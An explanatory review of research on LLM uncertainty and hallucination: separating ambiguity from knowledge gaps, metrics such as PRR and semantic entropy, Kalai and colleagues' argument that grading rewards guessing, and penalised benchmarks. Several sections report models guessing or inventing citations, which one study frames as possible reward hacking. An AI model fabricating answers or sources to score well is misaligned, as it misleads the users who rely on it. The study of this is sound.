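### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* used GPT-5 to write three versions of each of several hundred questions from the MAQA dataset. The first version has one right answer. The second has several right answers, any of which would do, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out an essential detail from the first version. For instance, a question about the first club to win three named football tournaments might refer only to "those tournaments".

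Graduate students checked every version, editing 218 of the 592 ambiguous questions and rejecting 26. After these checks, 539 complete sets remained. The topic and format stay the same within each set, so differences between versions should mostly reflect the cause the researchers introduced. Missing knowledge can affect all three versions, because a model may not know any of the right answers.

Five models answered the questions, and GPT-5 graded their responses. A response to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer.

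The main metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves when a system discards its most uncertain answers. The researchers discarded answers in order of uncertainty, up to 75 per cent of them, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over all the stages. They compared this average, A, with the averages for random and perfect discarding:

PRR = (A − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

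Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, and we discard them one at a time. Perfect discarding removes both wrong answers first, so accuracy on the remaining answers goes from 0.5 to 0.667, 1 and 1, an average of 0.792. Random discarding averages 0.5. If discarding by an uncertainty measure removes a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one, the average is 0.667. The PRR is this measure's gain over random discarding divided by the gain from perfect discarding, which is 0.167 / 0.292, or 0.57.

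The table gives the average PRR across the five models for 5 of the 16 measures. Semantic density is the share of probability on answers close in meaning to the greedy one.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
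| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |

All 16 uncertainty measures worked best when each question had one right answer. When a question has several, probability spreads across them, so a correct answer can look as uncertain as a mistake. Models usually picked one reading of an ambiguous question and answered it consistently, so their answers looked more certain than they should have.

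The results differed widely between models. When questions had several right answers, the PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the average fall. It barely changed for Qwen 2.5 14B and rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that small models may know only one of the right answers and keep repeating it.

Grading may also explain part of the fall. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 were about 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate when several answers were acceptable, although that should have made the questions easier. The judge marked a response wrong if it included anything outside MAQA's list of answers, so a large model would have lost credit for giving a right answer that was missing from the list.

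### How much uncertainty does ambiguity add?

The paper describes ambiguity as "deflating" uncertainty, but it compares answers to ambiguous questions with wrong answers to clear ones. A comparison with right answers to clear questions gives a different picture. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 80 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.804). When the researchers added the 539 ambiguous questions to the 167 that the model had got wrong, the AUROC was 0.734. These figures imply that an answer to an ambiguous question looked more uncertain than a right answer to a clear one about 71 per cent of the time:

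(706 × 0.734 − 167 × 0.804) / 539 = 0.71

The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 71 per cent for ambiguous questions and 73 per cent for wrong answers, so the model was almost equally uncertain in both cases. Ambiguity therefore raises uncertainty, though Gemma was less uncertain about ambiguous questions than about questions it got wrong. These results show a much stronger link between ambiguity and uncertainty than Staliūnaitė and colleagues found on AmbigQA, where the AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.54. One likely reason is that their clear questions included ones the model got wrong.

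The models almost never asked for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 19 of the 539 ambiguous questions and Qwen for 4, while the other three models never did. The prompt included instructions to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer", which discourages clarifying questions, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would ask in an ordinary conversation.

A smaller test used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering. Their token probabilities aren't available, so the test could include only five of the measures.

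| Model and measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4, number of different meanings | 0.441 | 0.182 | 0.355 | 0.280 |
| GPT-5.6, stated confidence | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 | 0.422 |
| GPT-5.6, number of different meanings | 0.340 | −0.029 | 0.265 | 0.216 |

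All five measures again did best when a question had one right answer. When several answers were right, counting the different meanings among GPT-5.6's sampled answers did slightly worse than discarding answers at random. Ambiguity lowered the PRR of stated confidence much less than it had with GPT-4.1, where it fell from 0.855 to 0.305. These two models may be better at accounting for ambiguity when they state their confidence.

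### What one distribution can't show

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no measure based only on a model's answer probabilities can reliably separate missing knowledge from a choice between right answers. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p*:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The cross-entropy, CE, is the model's total uncertainty. H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is zero if only one answer is right. KL(p* ‖ p) measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and Tomov and colleagues define missing knowledge as this quantity.

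When a question has one right answer, this error is −log of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees a substantial error. If no answer has a probability above 0.5, neither does the right one, so the error is at least 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can give a wrong answer a high probability. But such mistakes produce large errors, so they must be rare if the average error is small. Suppose the average error is 0.2 and, on 80 per cent of questions, the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.95. Then at least 92 per cent of those answers are right. If the average error is 1, the guaranteed share falls to 58 per cent.

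When a question can have several right answers, the entropy of a model's answers guarantees nothing about its error. For the request to name one princess in *Frozen*, Tomov and colleagues counted 188 Wikipedia passages that support Elsa and 91 that support Anna, so they set the true distribution at 0.67 and 0.33. A model that gave the two names those probabilities would have no error. If a different question had only one right answer, and a model gave it 0.33 and a wrong answer 0.67, the entropy would be the same but the error would be 1.1.

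The general proof follows the same steps. For any distribution the model gives over K answers, the true distribution could match it exactly, making the error zero. Alternatively, the only right answer could be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the error is at least log K. A formula that uses only the model's distribution gives the same result in both cases.

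Comparing several models isn't enough to tell the causes apart. If three models are each certain of a different answer, they disagree as much as possible. But if all three answers are right and equally common, the average of their predictions has no error.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated true distributions for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The table shows how often each measure correctly ranked two questions by the size of the model's error, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers six models, except in the row that combines three models, where it covers six sets of results.

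| Measure | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Results on MAQA are close to chance, as the theory predicts, and only somewhat better on AmbigQA. The proof doesn't cover classifiers that use activations, so the evidence in the last row is purely experimental.

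However, the error in this test measures how far a model's probabilities are from the proportions in Wikipedia, so it can be large even when the model's answers are right. A model that gives Elsa a probability of 0.99 and Anna 0.01 is always right, but has an error of 0.89. *Why Don't You Know?* graded answers as right or wrong, and semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.81 on questions with several right answers. Semantic entropy is therefore still useful for detecting false answers, even if it is little help in explaining why the model is uncertain.

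The proof applies only to measures based solely on the answer probabilities, so a method that uses other information could still find the cause of the uncertainty. Clarification ensembling, for example, gets that information by changing the question.

### Changing the wording, the weights or the sampling

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* also goes beyond a single distribution. It changes one part of the system at a time, collects five answers and calculates their semantic entropy:

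- For input ambiguity, GPT-5-nano rewords the question five times without changing its meaning, and the model answers each version with greedy decoding.
- For knowledge gaps, the researchers fine-tune five versions of the model, and each one answers the original question with greedy decoding.
- For decoding randomness, the original model answers the original question five times at a temperature of 0.7.

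The table gives the AUROC of each score for predicting wrong answers on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Questions | Model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

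A good AUROC shows that a score can predict errors, but not that it measures the cause it is named after, which is doubtful for all three scores.

The input score measures sensitivity to wording. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which Andrew Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on a particular day in 1993. The question is clear, but its rewordings produced different answers and a score of 0.72. When a model gives a fact under one wording but not another, it has a knowledge gap as defined earlier, and asking the user what they mean won't help. The score can also miss real ambiguity. A model that always names the winner of the men's World Cup would score zero on "Who won the cup?", even though every faithful rewording of that question is ambiguous.

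The knowledge score did no better than chance on TriviaQA, where missing facts should matter most, probably because the five versions are too similar. They share their original weights and training questions, and differ only in the random seed used to train a small set of added weights. If the original model lacks a fact, all five probably lack it and may make the same mistake. Disagreement between the three separately developed models that Tomov and colleagues compared did much better on TriviaQA, so it can be informative if the models are different enough.

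The decoding score is ordinary semantic entropy, which rises when the model's probabilities spread out, whatever the cause. If the model doesn't know the fact, greedy decoding will make its answers agree without making them more likely to be right. The researchers acknowledge that an ambiguous prompt can also increase variation between samples, and that their three scores don't add up to a total.

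The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. Two of Gemma's scores are well below 0.5, so its answers varied more when it was right than when it was wrong. Grading could be partly responsible. The main text describes a test based on overlapping words, while an appendix describes one in which the answer and the reference must entail each other. A correct full solution could fail either test when the reference is only a number.

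### A disputed calibration result

The researchers also sorted the TriviaQA questions by their input and decoding scores. The model was wrong on 17 per cent of questions when both scores were low and 83 per cent when both were high. The calibration error was largest, at 0.635, when both scores were low. The paper attributes this to underconfidence in the text but to overconfidence in a figure caption.

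The arithmetic supports the text. The researchers calculated the calibration error by converting each uncertainty score into a predicted chance of failure and comparing it with the actual failure rate. Overconfidence means predicting too few failures. Only 17 per cent of answers failed, so even predicting no failures would give an error of 0.17. At least 0.465 of the 0.635 error must therefore come from underconfidence, which means predicting too many failures.

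However, the model itself may not be underconfident, even though the converted scores are. A different conversion could give a much smaller calibration error without changing any of the model's answers.

### Diagnosing the cause from the answers

The content of disagreeing answers can be more informative than how much they vary. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. Both answers were correct, so the disagreement came from the ambiguous question rather than missing knowledge. When the model was asked about the energy changes in a torch, some answers treated the battery as a store of electrical energy instead of chemical energy, which suggests a knowledge gap.

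Nan and colleagues automated this kind of analysis. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model, o1-mini, then read the answers and attributed the uncertainty to ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. The researchers had no correct labels to check these attributions against, so they clarified every question and measured how much the entropy fell.

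| Questions | Model | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

Clarification reduced entropy most for questions labelled ambiguous, as it should if the labels are informative. But it also reduced entropy by 24 to 52 per cent for questions labelled as knowledge gaps, even though clarifying a question shouldn't supply missing knowledge. Some labels may be wrong, and some clarifications may hint at the answer.

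Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean. The researchers selected questions whose first ten answers varied a lot, so a second set of ten would probably vary less even without clarification. Resampling some of the questions unchanged would measure this effect.

In another test, the second model named the concept that seemed to be missing from answers to difficult physics and chemistry questions, and a web search supplied a passage about it. GPT-4o's accuracy on uncertain physics questions rose from 30 to 72 per cent, but Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28 to 35 per cent.

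This is good evidence that looking things up can help, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right, because a passage on the general topic might have helped as much. Nan and colleagues checked 40 of the questions by hand and found that 23 answers were still wrong after the search, mostly because of mistakes in logic or calculation, which fit neither of their two causes.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, tested whether models can identify why they are uncertain, using 650 questions labelled by the cause of uncertainty. Some questions lacked a necessary document, some were ambiguous, and some were too hard for a model even with the right documents. The model had to choose between searching for documents, asking the user and reasoning step by step.

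The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, chose correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 41 per cent for Llama 3 70B. Always asking the user would have been right 38 per cent of the time, because 250 of the 650 questions were ambiguous. Llama 3 70B came close to doing this, recognising 97 per cent of the ambiguous questions but only 12 per cent of those that lacked a document. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a yoga class in New York, the retrieved document is about London, and the model asks whether the user means London.

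These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at diagnosis. Whether a model asks for clarification also depends heavily on its instructions, so it is poor evidence of why the model is uncertain. In *Why Don't You Know?*, where the prompt called for only an answer, models almost never asked for clarification. When Liu and colleagues offered clarification as one of three options, models chose it too often.

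### When a knowledge gap hides an ambiguity

One cause of uncertainty can also hide another. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film may always answer "Scarlett Johansson" and appear certain. Learning about the 1967 film too would make it less certain.

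Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish "world ambiguity", the number of right answers that a question allows, from "model ambiguity", the number of those answers that a particular model can give. They estimate model ambiguity in three steps:

1. They ask the model several times to list every plausible answer.
2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, such as one that specifies the 1967 film.
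3. The model answers each clarified question several times, and the method keeps an answer only if the model reliably returns to it.

The model should decline if no answers remain, answer if one remains, and ask for clarification if more than one remains. Tang and colleagues tested this on models that included GPT-5.5. Their method was the best overall at detecting model ambiguity, while most earlier methods were close to chance.

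The approach has two weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that a model will pass the check if it consistently repeats a false answer. And under their rule, a model with information about only the 2016 film should answer immediately, even though the user may mean the 1967 one. That may be the best a model can do alone, but a system that could search for other readings might do better.

Knowing which questions are ambiguous may also be of limited use for predicting errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues gave an error predictor either yes-or-no ambiguity labels or the output of a classifier that estimated ambiguity from uncertainty scores. The labels came from human annotators for AmbigQA and from a language model for TriviaQA. These are the PRRs of two measures for Qwen3 14B:

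| Questions and measure | No ambiguity information | Yes-or-no labels | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

The estimates helped more than the labels they were meant to predict. The researchers suggest this is because a probability of ambiguity is more informative than a yes-or-no label. But that hardly explains the last row, where the labels didn't help at all and the estimates nearly tripled the score. The classifier's output probably contains other information about errors. The gain from the labels, 0.05 or less in these rows, is therefore probably a better estimate of what ambiguity itself contributes, although the TriviaQA labels are only approximate.

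### How separable are the causes?

Sampling noise is the easiest cause to isolate, because greedy decoding removes it. Ambiguity is fairly easy to separate from the other causes when someone supplies the right clarifications, but a model can write these clarifications only if it has learned the possible readings of the question.

Telling a knowledge gap from a question with several right answers is harder, because both can produce the same probabilities. The question's wording may be the best clue. "Name a desert animal" clearly invites several answers and "When was she born?" doesn't, whatever the model's probabilities are. But the wording isn't always enough, because someone who asks for "the" cause of a war may not realise that historians name several.

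None of these experiments tests whether predictions still compete when a question is clear, has one right answer and concerns a fact the model knows. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* tests sampling instead, and *Why Don't You Know?* tests questions with several right answers.

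## From low certainty to false answers

The usual explanation of how uncertainty leads to hallucination has four premises:

1. The model has no settled answer to the question.
2. Its probabilities therefore spread over several answers.
3. It gives one of those answers anyway.
4. An answer drawn from a spread-out distribution is probably false.

This argument works well for a stranger's birthday. A model that never learned the date has little basis for favouring one day over another, so if it names a day, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The argument is weaker for other causes of uncertainty.

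| Cause | No settled answer? | Spread-out probabilities? | Answers anyway? | Probably false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Usually | Usually, unless a familiar wrong answer dominates | Often | Yes, if there are many candidates |
| Ambiguous question | Not always, as it may have an answer for each reading | Often not | Usually | Depends on which reading the user meant |
| Multi-answer question | Yes, but it doesn't need one | Usually | Yes, as it should | No |
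| Competing predictions about a learned fact | Yes | Yes, by definition | Yes | Only if wrong answers have most of the probability |

Multi-answer questions are the clearest exception, since all the likely answers can be right.

The argument often fails for ambiguous questions because models tend to settle on one reading, so when the user meant another, the model gives a wrong answer with high certainty. The same can happen when a model lacks a fact and gives a familiar wrong answer instead.

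Calling an uncertain answer "probably false" is often too strong, even when the question has only one right answer. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an entropy of 1.37 bits. On questions like this, greedy decoding is right 60 per cent of the time and sampling only 44 per cent (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²), so whether the answer is probably false depends on the decoding procedure.

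Models can also base their guesses on related information. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that tests when models decline to answer, includes questions about pages that appeared after some models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B still scored 19.8 per cent without access to those pages, which the paper attributes to correct guesses based on older information. It is therefore safer to say only that lower certainty makes a false answer more likely when a question has one right answer.

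### Writing true statements and recognising them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for why a model trained only on true text would still produce falsehoods, and a separate argument for why post-training doesn't stop it. Kalai and colleagues published their argument about grading in *Nature* in 2026.

The mathematical argument shows that a model can't reliably write true statements unless its probabilities also separate true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements come from V, as often as they occur in the training text, and half are random picks from E. The language model serves as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|,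 where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. They prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the total probability that the model gives to false statements. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces statements to which it gives a probability above the threshold with how often the training text contains them.

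The proof uses the fact that the judge's misclassification rate is the average of two shares, the share of errors it accepts and the share of true statements it rejects.

- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge accepts a tenth of the errors, the model must therefore give them more than a tenth of its total probability.
- If the model is well calibrated, the share of true statements that the judge rejects is about the same as the probability the model gives to everything below the threshold. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on errors.

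Adding the two gives the formula. For example, if a well-calibrated model misjudges 10 per cent of the statements and there are far more possible errors than valid statements, at least about 20 per cent of what it writes must be false.

An unknown birthday has one valid date and 364 errors. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. This gives a misclassification rate of 0.5. With δ at zero, the formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate.

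The term |V|/|E| also makes the argument of little use for questions with many good answers. If a request has 50 good answers and 50 plausible bad ones, the formula subtracts 1, so it guarantees some errors only if the judge does worse than chance.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use this approach to estimate how often a model will err on facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Their estimate is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

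Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20 per cent. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next birthday in similar text will be one that the training text never gave. A model calibrated to the training text will give dates for people whose birthdays are missing from it about as often as similar text does, but it can only guess those dates.

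The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The correction for N matters more than the usual summary of the result suggests. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ at zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent for a million examples and 19 per cent for a billion.

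The bound allows a model to get the singletons themselves right. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, so a good enough learner could remember every fact it saw once. Real models often can't do this. In Lu and Zhang's training experiments, small models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, so actual error rates may be well above the bound.

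### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is realistic, but expect real conditions to produce more errors. The singleton bound also requires each answer to be random and independent of the others. Birthdays nearly meet this requirement, but birthplaces don't, because a person's name can be a clue to their country.

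*Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. If a model is trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The 2025 version is more flexible because it lets the analyst choose which statements count as errors.

The framework still evaluates an answer using only the prompt and the response. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, the framework can't count this as an error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out this kind of ambiguity. The proof therefore covers missing knowledge and some failures of computation.

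Their example of a failed computation is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. The question is clear and the word is in the prompt, so neither ambiguity nor a missing fact explains the varying answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to a model poorly suited to the task, partly because it processes the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters.

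The calibration term has caused the most confusion. The bound applies to base models, whose training keeps δ small, and does not cover a model that departs from its training text by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues counter claims that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system would be much less useful than a chatbot, but it shows that language models make these errors by answering questions they could decline.

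### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score, however small the chance of being right. Asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question also scores zero.

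"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric, but even it could score "I don't know" below an otherwise fair answer that contained a hallucination.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth:

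p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so the 10 per cent guess has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 9, or −8. For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. The *Nature* test described earlier gave 75 per cent credit for a refusal, which sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

Stating the threshold matters because the best policy depends on it. A model that answers when it is 60 per cent sure should gain points on average if t is 0.5 and lose points if t is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties in mainstream benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess on those tests, because a guess still scores better than declining when the search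 finds nothing.

Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) reports OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models on short factual questions, without web search:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more cautious model | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| The less cautious model | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The less cautious model was 2 percentage points more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, so a penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. It answered almost all the questions that the other model declined, and its small gain in accuracy suggests that most of those extra answers were close to blind guesses.

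### Do the incentives cause the guessing?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this explanation, arguing that a language model never chooses between answering and declining. The model only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't stop it from generating something.

This objection seems weak. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely. OpenAI's two models both generated text token by token, yet one declined to answer 52 times as often as the other. The criticism is more useful as a warning that words such as "guess" and "bluff" suggest deliberation. The argument requires only that training makes some outputs more probable than others.

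A more serious gap is that developers may choose between models by their benchmark scores without rewarding the same behaviour in training. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the 2025 paper with Adam Kalai and two others, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. The four did not retrain a model under different grading rules to see whether it guessed less.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closer to an experimental test. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models at different stages of training. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting answers.

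Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, while the three base models fabricated less when asked. The gap between these two effects was 47.8 percentage points, and it was still 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more models, including a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations. Asking for citations had a larger effect than asking for an equally long answer.

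These results fit the incentive account, but its most specific prediction failed. If rewards for well-sourced answers had taught models to invent sources, post-training should have increased fabrication most where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and Naboulsi found no such pattern. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the other results, since a model trained to do what users ask will produce citations when asked for them, even if no one rewarded false ones. The fabrication rates are also uncertain, because a language model checked the citations by searching for them, and for part of the study it often failed to confirm works that exist. This made fabrication look more common than it was.

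Naboulsi's verdict, "possibly, but not proven", is a fair summary of the incentive account as a whole. Most benchmarks clearly reward guessing. To show that this causes models to guess, someone would have to vary the reward during training and compare the results.

### A default refusal in Claude

Looking inside a model can show what happens when it answers instead of declining. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more interpretable copy of the network out of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features affected one another. They then suppressed or strengthened groups of features in the original model to check whether its output changed as expected.

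"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and makes the model say it can't answer. When a question contains a familiar name, "known entity" features suppress this circuit. The model therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines when the name is unfamiliar.

A model can give a false answer when it recognizes a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an example involving Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. According to Naru News, when asked for a paper by such a researcher, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written. His name was evidently familiar enough to switch off the model's refusal, even though it couldn't recall any of his papers.

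On this account, whether the model answers depends on how familiar the subject is, which is different from how widely the model's probabilities spread over possible answers. This helps explain why a model may answer despite low certainty. It also fits the earlier finding by Ni and colleagues that familiar names can raise confidence in wrong answers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Do I Know This Entity?*, which strengthens the evidence for this mechanism. Using sparse autoencoders, they found directions in models' activations that indicate whether the model recognises an entity as one it can recall facts about.

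It is unclear how many hallucinations the mechanism explains. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists and don't estimate how common it is. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is now two years old. A circuit that responds to names would also be little help with a question such as "Who won the cup?", where it is unclear which cup the user means.

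### Specific answers about unfamiliar names

A model that lacks a fact can guess, decline to answer, or say something more general. A model asked for Kalai's birthday could have correctly answered "sometime in autumn." But right-or-wrong grading may give that answer no more credit than a wrong date.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models give a less specific answer when they are unsure. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as a conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for. Someone unsure where the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper was born might say "Australia" instead of naming a state or a city.

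The researchers used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and whose training text is public. They replaced the names of real people, companies and products with invented ones of a similar kind. In a sample of names, the real ones typically appeared hundreds of times in the training text, and the invented ones at most a few times. The models then completed sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in".

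For models with more than 2 billion parameters, a linear classifier on the activations distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. Another classifier could predict whether a completion would be specific or general from the activations just before it. Yet the models overwhelmingly gave specific completions for both kinds of name, even though no specific completion could be correct for an invented one.

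An early token might have committed the models to a specific answer, as in the earlier forking examples. To check, the researchers compared the probabilities of ready-made completions that were either general and true or specific and false. The larger models still favoured the specific completions, while the smallest favoured the general ones. Adding context about the person strengthened the preference for specific answers.

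The activations therefore contained information that could have prompted a more cautious answer, but it had little effect on what the models wrote. This result may not apply directly to chatbots, because Pythia models are base models that nobody trained to admit uncertainty. In ordinary text, "was born in" nearly always precedes a place or a date, so a good imitation of that text will be specific too. The classifier may also detect only how rare a name is, not whether the model could answer a question about that person. Srinivas and colleagues propose training or steering models to be less specific about unfamiliar subjects, but they haven't yet tested this.

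### How often current models guess

The best current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The benchmark measures both how many facts a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, reports three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate asks how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one:

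hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79 per cent, so it must have answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. Of the 21 per cent it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 57 per cent, which is its hallucination rate.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, so it answered at most 4 per cent of all questions wrongly. Three settings of Fable 5.2 took the top places, so Gemini's net score was no higher than 64. These figures imply that Gemini got at most about two thirds of the questions right and declined or gave a partial answer on most of the others. Fable 5.2 is more likely than Gemini to answer correctly, but also much more likely to give a false answer.

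A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 per cent, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The choice between the two larger models depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, which is worse than declining every question. It might decline more often, though, if the prompt stated the penalty.

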